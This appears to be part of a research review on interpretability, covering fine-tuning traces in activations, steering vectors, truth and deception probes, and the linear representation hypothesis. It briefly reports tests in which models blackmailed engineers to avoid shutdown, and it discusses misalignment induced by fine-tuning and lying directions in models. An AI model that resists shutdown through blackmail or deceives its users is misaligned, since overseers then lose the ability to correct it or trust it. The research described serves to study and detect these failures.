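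The gains that tiny updates miss are harder to classify. On AIME 2024, a 30-question exam, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4 questions (13.3 per cent) before fine-tuning, 6 (20.0 per cent) with 196 trained parameters and 12 (40.0 per cent) after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may have created a new ability that let the model solve the additional six, or it may have elicited an existing ability that 196 parameters could not reach. A 26-byte update can hardly do anything except elicit existing abilities, so its success does not show that full fine-tuning does nothing more.

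Backtracking falls between the two categories because the original Llama already had the representation, but the response to it was new. Adding the vector to the original Llama strengthened the representation but could not produce the response.

A more direct test would be to sample the original model thousands of times on problems that only the trained one solves. If correct solutions appeared occasionally, training would mainly have made them more probable. If none appeared, that would be evidence of a new ability, though not proof. Reinforcement learning reinforces only solutions the model already writes, but each round changes what it writes next, so many rounds may lead to solutions the original model would practically never have produced.

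## Is the simplicity an artefact of narrow fine-tuning?

Most of the fine-tuned models discussed so far learned from data with a single theme, such as bad medical advice, insecure code, or numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. A constant push towards the theme makes every example more probable, so training is likely to produce such a push, and researchers who look for a single vector should expect to find one. Developers train their products on a mixture of many tasks, where no single push helps with everything. We may therefore learn little about ordinary training from the simple mechanisms found in these experiments.

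Fine-tuning only on text about one theme doesn't reward a model for learning when to apply a push, as a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose that a push of strength α changes the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) by −2α + α² on text about the theme, so a moderate push helps and a large one overshoots. On unrelated text, which the original model already predicts about as well as it can, the push adds α². If all the data is about the theme, the best strength is 1, which lowers the loss by 1. With an equal amount of unrelated text, a constant push changes the total loss by −2α + 2α², so the best strength is 0.5 and the loss falls by only 0.5. A push applied only to text about the theme would still lower the loss by 1, so mixed data rewards a model for learning to apply it selectively.

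### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such pushes in 33 models fine-tuned from seven original models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six had been trained to play a guessing game about a secret word, and one, a Qwen model, had come to favour cats after training on number sequences.

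The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference in activations for each of the first five tokens:

δ = mean of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

To read these vectors, they used a prompt such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", which teaches the model to repeat its input. They replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ and recorded which words the model predicted next. For the cat-loving model, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the groups of models, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject at the best of the five positions.

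Adding δ to a fine-tuned model also made its text resemble the training data. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with a preference for cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice suggested tripling the risk. This test strengthened a shift already present in the fine-tuned models, so it does not show that δ would produce the same behaviour in the original models.

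As a more objective check, they gave the results to GPT-5, acting as an automated investigator, and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. It could also put a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of cases where GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject (a grade of 2 or more) and where it also got many of the details right (4 or more).

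| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Broad subject | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Without them | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The activation differences made the investigator more than twice as successful at identifying the broad subject and 30 times as successful on details. The second ratio is fragile because the success rate without the differences was only 1 per cent, so a small change in that rate would change the ratio a lot. With a weaker investigator, GPT-5 Chat, the success rate on details was 60 per cent with the differences and 6 per cent without them, a ratio of ten. Both results suggest that a model's activations on the first few words of an unrelated web page contain a good deal of information about its fine-tuning.

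The push is strong even compared with the effects of chat training. For five false facts in two models, the team repeated the comparison with the model from before any chat training as the baseline. The differences then included everything the model had learned from chat training, yet the investigator did about as well as before.

### Does the model use the push?

Minder and colleagues suspect that the push is a form of overfitting, meaning that it helps on the training data and hurts elsewhere. To test this, they reset each fine-tuned activation's component along δ to its value in the original model. With r as the direction of δ, the new activation is

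h′ = h_fine-tuned + (r · h_original − r · h_fine-tuned) r

The reset made the training documents harder to predict in all three models tested. It made ordinary web text easier to predict in a Qwen model and a Llama model, as the overfitting account implies, but slightly harder in Gemma 3 1B, though by no more than control vectors did. These controls were differences between pairs of the original model's activations, which makes them a stricter comparison than random vectors.

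One reply to the objection is that a mechanism produced by overfitting can still be the correct explanation of how a model works. If training gave a network a constant push, the network works by that push, even if better training would have avoided it. The reset is good evidence for this limited kind of claim, because the team measured the push in the fine-tuned model's own activations, and removing it made the model worse at what it had been trained to do.

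But the reset measured how well models predict their training documents, not how they behave elsewhere, which is what needs explaining. In a separate experiment, the team retrained the misaligned models with ordinary chat data mixed in. This weakened the push, but the models remained misaligned, and the misalignment rate depended far more on the subject of the bad advice than on the mixing. If broad misalignment were simply the behavioural effect of this push, it should have fallen as the push weakened. The two might still be linked, because the push did not disappear completely and a weaker one may be enough to cause misalignment.

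### What mixing in other data removes

For three false facts, the team also mixed up to 80,000 unrelated documents into the 40,000 training documents. Even 4,000 unrelated documents made the training subject much harder to read from the activations. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade never exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This effect on learning was smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models.

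In the calculation above, adding 10 per cent of unrelated text would reduce the best constant push only from 1 to 0.91, but the observed drop was much larger. A push may do far more damage on unrelated text than the calculation assumes, so that a little of this text is enough to suppress it. Or the mixed models may have learned the switch, and may still push in the same direction when the subject comes up.

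Activation differences on unrelated text cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the push would be absent there in both cases. The team found that resetting the component along δ did less damage on the training documents in the mixed models, which suggests that those models relied less on it. But a δ measured on unrelated text could miss a push that appears only on text about the subject. Even a rank-one LoRA update can produce such a push.

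Blocking the push during training was less effective than mixing. The researchers fine-tuned three models while ablating the space spanned by five of the difference vectors, but a substantial trace remained in all three, and the investigator's grades fell, as intended, in only one. Other directions evidently served the same purpose, so the pressure for a constant push comes from the data and does not depend on one particular direction being available.

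### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

Another reply is that narrow fine-tuning could not have created some of these directions. Nadaf extracted a subspace for reckless speakers before any fine-tuning, and removing it throughout training prevented misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its original training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent when random directions were added. The effect is small, but the second model had not been through the first model's fine-tuning, so its layers must already have been able to respond to the direction.

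This reply is convincing about representation but much less so about mechanism. A model may represent recklessness along a direction that broad training never uses to change its behaviour, but narrow data could still be the reason that training pushes along that direction on every prompt. The two accounts fit together well, because the original model supplies the concept, which explains why the push has such wide effects, and the uniform data explains why the push is constant.

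Refusal is a better counterexample, because Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in models that had been through their developers' ordinary chat training, which covers many tasks. So a behaviour can have a simple control without narrow fine-tuning. But refusal depends on the prompt, so this result does not show that broad training adds a constant vector.

### Full fine-tuning on the same narrow data

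Full fine-tuning did not remove the simplicity in models trained on false facts, as it should have if low-rank adapters were the cause. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three small models, the trace was slightly stronger than with LoRA. In Gemma 3 1B, they could even read the subject of the false facts from the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the original model's.

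Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a different result. Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine similarity between their misalignment direction and the average change in activations after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Training method | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 |

On a separate set of texts, all the similarities were negative, but their order was the same. Fine-tuning on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA produced weight changes 3.7 times as concentrated on the direction as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. This concentration did not appear with a persona vector built by another method, so it may depend on how the researchers obtained the direction.

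The data was equally narrow under both methods, so a shared theme does not by itself make training use the misalignment direction. Subliminal learning shows a similar dependence on the training method when data is scarce. A shared theme may instead produce a constant push towards something else. The most obvious feature the insecure-code examples share is that they are code, and the fully fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions in code. The overfitting objection predicts this habit quite well but does not predict broad misalignment, so narrowness can explain why there is a constant push but not why the push has a particular meaning.

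### What broader training leaves behind

Minder and colleagues also tested their method on ordinary chat training, comparing three Qwen and Llama models with the same models before that training. The differences in activations revealed the chat training no more clearly than the models' average activations did. They also tested three models trained to interpret biomedical, food and satellite images, whose data was specialised but more varied. The trace was faint, but an investigator that saw the differences and could ask no questions still did clearly better than one that could ask 50 questions without seeing them. The trace therefore seems to weaken gradually as the training data broadens.

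The chat result is hard to interpret because a constant push could exist and go unrecognised. Words like "culinary" can reveal that a model was trained on cakes, but it is not obvious which words would reveal a push towards answering as an assistant. The team also did not know the developers' training data, so they used another chat dataset as a stand-in and gave the grading model only a generic description of chat training.

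Another way to compare models is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a 2025 paper by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, trains one with 73,728 features on a single layer of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a crosscoder to compare a base model with versions trained by supervised and reinforcement learning. Crosscoders suit training that changes many things, but a long list of changed features would not settle whether the simplicity is an artefact of narrow fine-tuning, because one vector might still reproduce most of a given behaviour. Only an intervention would show whether it does.

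In image generation, training on varied prompts can still produce a simple change. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* covers a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce images that people prefer. Fixed vectors raised the model's score by about 1.4 points, close to the 1.5 gained by the full adapter, while random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.7. The change to the weights was less simple, since keeping only its rank-one part preserved 43 per cent of the gain. Training rewarded the same kind of improvement on every prompt, so simplicity may depend on how uniform the required change is, whatever the range of subjects. Training a model to reason carefully on every problem would also require a uniform change.

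Training a model to behave well often has narrow effects, although it might seem to be another uniform change. Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a summary of recent research, describes an example. Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios suppressed the behaviour in that test but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits.

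OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results of the same kind for one model. Midtraining comes between a model's original training and its training as an assistant. Adding documents about misaligned AI at this stage made the model less aligned in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

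A constant push towards good character should affect behaviour almost everywhere, so these results are evidence that alignment training often fails to produce one. They also count against the simplest version of the overfitting objection, because training on the blackmail scenarios did not have broad effects even though they shared a theme, as bad medical advice does. However, none of these studies shows how many directions the training changed, and a single push that switches on only in scenarios like the training ones would generalise just as poorly.

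### An experiment that would separate the two readings

Researchers could train a series of models on the same bad advice, diluted with more and more ordinary data until the advice makes up a realistic share, perhaps 1 per cent. They would have to adjust the training so that every model gives misaligned answers at about the same rate, because otherwise a weaker push might only mean that a model had learned less.

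They would then record activation differences on the test questions and on unrelated text, and count how many directions they must reset to halve the rate of misaligned answers. As a control, they could reset the same number of directions associated with the ordinary data. Minder and colleagues have already trained misaligned models on one such mixture, but they measured the push on unrelated text and did not report resetting it while the models answered the test questions.

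If one direction is enough in the narrow models but the most diluted ones need dozens, the simplicity would be an artefact of the data, and the narrow models would be a poor guide to how misalignment arises in ordinary training. If one direction is enough in all the models, but is active only on certain questions in the diluted ones, narrow data would explain why the direction is active regardless of the question in the narrow models, but not why one direction is enough.

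## Which other behaviours can a single vector steer?

Refusal, risk-taking and bad advice are well-known cases partly because steering works on them. To find out how typical they are, researchers have to test behaviours chosen without regard to the result. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality, opinions and attitudes to risk, and picked many of the sets at random from a larger collection.

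Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. The team computed the difference in means between a model's activations on the two kinds of answer, and added this vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they recorded the score of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the score of the other, and fitted a straight line to this difference against the vector's strength. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

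For every behaviour, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions (a negative slope), and for several behaviours it did so on almost half. An average can hide this, because if steering raises the gap by 3 on 60 per cent of questions and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average still rises by 1.

Some of the variation came from the format. The vector for one behaviour worked better when the matching answer was "B", and the vector for another worked better when it was "A", although the team had balanced the letters in the training data. For many behaviours, most of the variation remained unexplained.

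The vectors generalised better to prompts with added instructions. Behaviours that steered well on the original prompts usually steered well on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B. But the more the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, the less well the vectors tended to transfer. This is a practical problem, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

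### What predicts success

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues repeated the test on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. In a longer analysis, Braun identified two geometric properties of the training data that predict which behaviours can be steered well.

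One is directional agreement. Each training question i gives its own difference Δᵢ between the activations on the two answers, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between Δᵢ and s. If all the differences have the same length L, then

‖s‖ = L × agreement

because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. In Braun's data, the typical difference was about twice as long as s for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. By this formula, agreement was about 0.5 for the former and below 0.25 for the latter. Five hundred unrelated directions would give about 0.04, so even the behaviours that barely steer have some direction in common.

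The other property is how well the two groups of activations separate along s:

d′ = |difference between the group means| / typical spread within a group

If the group means are 2 apart and the spread within each group is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the spread is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily, so a shift that suits the average activation is wrong for many others.

Braun considers several explanations for unreliable steering. The vector may be entangled with other concepts and change them too. It may push activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. Or adding a constant may be too simple for the behaviour. The results favour the last explanation, because the activation differences varied much more in direction for the hard behaviours, while the relative variation in their lengths was about the same for all behaviours. Better training prompts did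 not help. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but with every kind, steering moved 29 to 43 per cent of questions the wrong way, and largely the same behaviours were hard to steer.

These tests did not measure entanglement or departures from the usual range, so both could still contribute. Tan and colleagues also raise a more mundane explanation for low agreement, which is that a dataset with one label may cover several behaviours, each with its own good direction.

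Braun also found that trained classifiers could separate the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that steered badly. But the classifiers had only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of that size in that many dimensions. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours linearly.

### Linear accessibility

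Braun's measures describe the data used to build a vector. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, instead asks whether the model could already turn its activations at a given layer into the right word. The measure, linear accessibility, takes the activation at that layer, skips all the later layers and converts it directly into token scores:

A(layer) = share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest score

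Billa compared accessibility with steering on 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid, measuring how much a difference-in-means vector raised the probability of the target word. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's best accessibility and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with almost no accessibility and no effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

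The likely reason is that a vector added late in the network goes almost straight to the output. When Billa converted the continent vector for Gemma 2 2B directly into token scores, the target word ranked third out of about 256,000 tokens, and steering raised its probability by 20 percentage points. For odd and even numbers, the target ranked below 13,000th and steering raised its probability by less than one point, although the concept's accessibility of 0.27 had predicted that steering would work.

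Probe accuracy was a much worse predictor of where steering would work. For five broader groups of tasks, including arithmetic and geography, a trained probe was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer of Gemma, yet steering in the early layers had no effect.

Billa also took the prompts on which the model's top prediction was not the target and grouped them by features of their activations. The shares below are ranges across three groups of tasks.

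| Type of failure | Share of failures (per cent) | What the activations show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90 | A negative component along the steering direction, which Billa attributes to missing knowledge |
| Looks like success | 10–35 | Nothing unusual, and the correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Unstable | 10–27 | Small random changes have large effects on the output |
| Low engagement | about 10 | Little component along the direction and little response to any change |

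If Billa is right about the commonest failure, a better vector would not fix it.

The measure suits facts with one-word answers better than dispositions. In Gemma, accessibility was zero in the middle layers, and steering towards facts failed there. Vectors for refusal and risk, however, often work in middle layers, because later layers still have to process them. Billa therefore used a different measure to test refusal in a small Llama model: how well the direction separated harmful from benign requests. This separation correlated with the steering effect across layers (0.945), which agrees with Braun's finding about separation.

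### Truthfulness

Much of the work on truth directions tests only whether a probe can read them. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always gets the order backwards.

Some probes transfer well between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks earlier results against a classifier that uses only the wording. After training on statements about cities and their negations, that classifier was at chance (50 per cent accuracy) on negated statements about Spanish translations, but published probes were 96 per cent accurate in Llama 2 13B and 99 per cent in the 70B version. Other probes, trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, were only 7 per cent accurate in the 13B model and 55 per cent in the 70B, so the 13B model's probe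 had learned something close to the opposite of truth.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found the same kind of reversal in Llama 3.1 8B. In early layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near zero on statements containing "not". By the middle layers, it handled both. A probe for simple sums also transferred to facts about cities, with an AUROC of 0.96, but it did much worse on sums with two operations. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so the difficulty of the counting may not be the only cause of the lower score.

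In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well between five kinds, including logic, fiction and ethics. Their scores fell to about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction.

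A single probe trained on all these kinds together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside specific ones. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because one probe can work in two domains even if the network represents truth in them separately. For example, if truth lies along x in one domain and along y in the other, a probe along x + y can detect both.

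The general direction was also worse for steering. The test measured the ratio of the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to correct and wrong answers on 1,024 factual questions. Directions for specific domains multiplied this ratio by about 1.05 on average, and the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93. Both effects are small, and the questions were all factual, which favours directions from factual domains.

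*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks rarely transfer, and describes most pairs as nearly orthogonal because their cosine similarity is below 0.5. That is a loose threshold, since random directions in these models score within a few hundredths of zero. Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure here anyway, because it counts dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. They weight each dimension by the data's covariance Σ:

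cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Two probes with directions u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, weighting each dimension by its variance gives a similarity of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the probes rank such data in nearly the same order. Weighted similarity explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary similarity. Some of the low similarities in this field may therefore reflect dimensions in which the data barely varies.

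### Deception

Deception probes lose accuracy on new data too. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B as it processed the same unfinished factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on data like the training set but no more than 0.722 on new datasets. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that one general probe improved detection by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight would have improved it by 0.108.

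Steering results range from complete failure to large effects. *Rift* (2026) describes a direction that separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding this direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it while the model was lying did not restore the truth in any of eight cases.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the opposite result in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, using one honesty vector under two steering rules. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, the vector raised the honesty score from 53.6 per cent to 81.2 per cent under one rule and 75.5 per cent under the other. In a game where two impostors have to deceive the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other side's win rate from 49 per cent to 95 and 80 per cent under the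 two rules. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score to 46.2 per cent, and the original model's vector raised it to 79.4 per cent under the better rule.

The two studies use different models, vectors and steering rules, so model size may not explain their different results. But eight cases in a very small model are weak evidence that deception is generally readable but not steerable.

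Researchers usually get deception directions by telling a model to lie, but they worry about spontaneous lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests directions from both instructed and spontaneous deception on prompts where the model deceives without being told to. The table shows a judge's average deception score after each direction is subtracted at two strengths.

| Source of the direction | Fabrication, 0.5 | Fabrication, 1 | Omission, 0.5 | Omission, 1 |
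|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 6.2 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Instructed lies, prompt | 1.0 | 1.3 | 25.6 | 17.4 |
| Instructed lies, response | 1.1 | 2.0 | 31.8 | 26.3 |
| Spontaneous lies, prompt | 1.4 | 3.6 | 25.8 | 14.0 |
| Spontaneous lies, response | 2.3 | 20.4 | 37.4 | 55.2 |

At the lower strength, all four directions reduced both kinds of deception, and those from instructed lies did about as well as the others or better. Six random directions left the fabrication score between 4.5 and 7.0. So these directions transfer, at least for suppression. But at double the strength, the direction from spontaneous responses made the model more deceptive than it was unsteered. This reversal fits the idea that strong steering pushes activations outside their usual range.

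A vector can also be useful for steering only when it is subtracted. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a direction that corresponds to whether a model knows an answer. On questions the model still answered in a separate check, subtracting this direction raised the rate at which it denied knowing the answer from 5 to 70 per cent. Random directions raised the rate by at most 10 points. Adding the direction had no usable effect.

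### Sycophancy

Truth probes are poor at detecting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and chat training seems to be partly responsible. The probes' score on sycophantic lies fell from 0.74 before chat training to 0.62 afterwards in Ying and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

The word "sycophancy" also covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes between agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and flattery. In three models with up to 30 billion parameters, steering along the difference-in-means direction for one of these behaviours changed that behaviour with little effect on the other two.

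A vector need not be specific to one behaviour to have such a selective effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering sharply reduced agreement with false claims, while the model still agreed with correct claims about hard facts more than 70 per cent of the time. Yet the vector aligned almost equally with the subspaces for the two kinds of agreement. Perhaps the score for agreeing exceeded the score for disagreeing by more when the claim was correct. If the lead were 2 on false claims and 6 on correct ones, for example, subtracting 3 would reverse the model's answer only on the false claims.

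*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction that makes a model give in when a user pushes back, but found no usable linear one in the two small models it tested. It also cites an earlier study in which probes could detect sycophancy in the residual stream, but steering worked only through a few attention heads in the middle layers.

The direction that best detects a behaviour is often not the one that best steers it. Bajwa and Poesio found that trained classifiers detected deception better, while differences in means steered it better. For sycophancy the pattern was reversed, which they attribute partly to the data. Their comparison therefore doesn't support a general rule about which method to use for which purpose.

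### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Honesty rose from 53.6 per cent without steering to 81.2 per cent with it. This comparison does not show whether asking for honesty in the prompt would work just as well, which matters to anyone choosing a method.

Comparisons on other tasks gave mixed results. Hewitt and colleagues' invented words worked somewhat better than written descriptions of the same concepts, but a fixed task vector did worse than examples in the prompt in Kwon and colleagues' tests. Adila and colleagues' trained vectors came close to full fine-tuning on average. Vectors trained directly on the desired output did well in these comparisons, but most of the vectors for truth, deception and sycophancy are simple averages or probe directions, which have not been optimised for steering.

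### Which behaviours work

Whether a behaviour steers well seems to depend more on the behaviour, and the data used to define it, than on the model. Tan and colleagues' steerability scores for Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77. In Billa's experiments, a concept's accessibility in Gemma 2 2B predicted steering effects in Qwen 7B and Llama 8B almost as well as its accessibility in those models did. Model size still matters somewhat, since five of 23 concepts were accessible enough to steer in the smallest Pythia model and nine in the two largest.

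A single vector most clearly succeeds in steering stances that a model can already take on almost any subject, such as refusing, agreeing or being honest. It most clearly fails when the behaviour depends on a result that the model has to work out for each input, such as whether a number is odd. This fits the earlier finding that a vector can select an operation the network already has but cannot supply a new one. The pattern is not yet a rule for predicting new cases, and Braun lists predicting steerability from a description of a behaviour as future work.

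A concept can steer well in one test and not at all in another. Chat models represent harm clearly enough that steering along a harmfulness direction can make them refuse a harmless request. But when Billa tried to steer Gemma 2 2B between the words "dangerous" and "safe", accessibility was zero and the target word's probability rose by 0.1 percentage points.

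## Are concepts always stored as straight directions?

A vector may fail to steer a behaviour because the network doesn't store the relevant concept along a single direction. Most of the methods described so far rely on the concept being stored that way, since a difference in means, a probe and an ablation each use one direction at a time. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is well supported for many concepts but has clear exceptions.

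### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in networks that give each word a vector, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". Adding a single vector thus seems to lead from male words to female ones. The pattern is less general than this example suggests, as Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but under 30 per cent in a larger one.

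The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks represent all the concepts they use as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some of them this way. One counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". Evidence for the weak form in one model also doesn't automatically apply to another, which may lack the direction found in the first. Many researchers still assume the hypothesis to justify a method. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the hypothesis by name in 2025, compared with two in 2022.

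Park and colleagues proposed a causal form in 2024. It concerns pairs that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", and requires that the differences between all such pairs lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. The second and third requirements roughly match the representation and control claims, but none of the three is a mechanism claim. The causal form also doesn't fit concepts without an opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, though researchers have found a direction for the bridge in one of Anthropic's models.

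*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If a representation counts as the same after one dimension is stretched, for example, "at right angles" has no fixed meaning, because stretching changes angles.

### Why expect directions at all?

One reason for a network to store concepts as directions is that layers read their input linearly. Each neuron in an MLP starts from a dot product w · h between its weights w and the input h, so it can detect a concept that lies along a direction in one step. If the concept has a more complicated form, the network needs extra layers or neurons to decode it.

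The final layer gives a more formal reason. A model scores each token y by the dot product h · u_y, where u_y is that token's output vector, so

log (P(queen) / P(king)) = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The model's preference for "queen" over "king" is therefore linear in h, and adding a positive multiple of u_queen − u_king always raises it. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a 2024 argument that next-token prediction combined with gradient descent promotes linear representations.

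But the formal results apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has explained this mismatch, though frequency in the training data may be part of the answer. In two language models, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives.

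### More concepts than dimensions

A residual stream with 5120 dimensions has room for only 5120 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model uses far more directions than it has dimensions and keeps them nearly at right angles. This can work because only a few concepts matter at a time. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of "Paris", which might be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art" but is unlikely to include "baseball".

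The cost is interference. Suppose an activation is a sum of concept vectors aⱼ with strengths zⱼ, and a probe b₁ reads the first concept:

b₁ · h = z₁ (b₁ · a₁) + z₂ (b₁ · a₂) + z₃ (b₁ · a₃) + …

Every term after the first is an error. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a layer needs to keep such errors small when at most k of m concepts are active at once. If later layers could use any decoding method, about k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough, which is a classical result. If they have to read linearly, k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. (All three leave out constant factors.)

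Linear and general decoding both allow the number of concepts to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is possible in principle. But doubling k, the number of concepts active at once, roughly doubles the dimensions needed for general decoding and nearly quadruples those needed for linear decoding.

A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of about 1/√d, so if k concepts are active and their errors all have the same sign, the errors add up to about k/√d. Keeping this total below ε takes about k²/ε² dimensions. With 20 active concepts and 5120 dimensions, the worst-case error is about 0.28, although errors with random signs would mostly cancel and leave about 0.06.

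Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the one along which the network writes it. Suppose the network writes "cat" along a_cat = (1, 0) and "happy" along a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The probe b_cat = (1, −0.75) gives 1 for a_cat and 0 for a_happy, so it reads "cat" without interference, yet its cosine similarity with a_cat is only 0.8. Steering towards "cat" requires a_cat rather than b_cat, which may be one reason why the direction that best detects a behaviour is often not the one that best steers it.

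A follow-up paper, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), derives predictions from the hypothesis and tests them on two models that turn a text into a single vector. If every activation is a sum of a few features from one long list, larger sparse autoencoders should find the same common features as smaller ones, plus some rarer ones. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. This is good evidence that many features are stable, but it doesn't explain the roughly 30 per cent that lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary.

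### Othello: a question of the right concept

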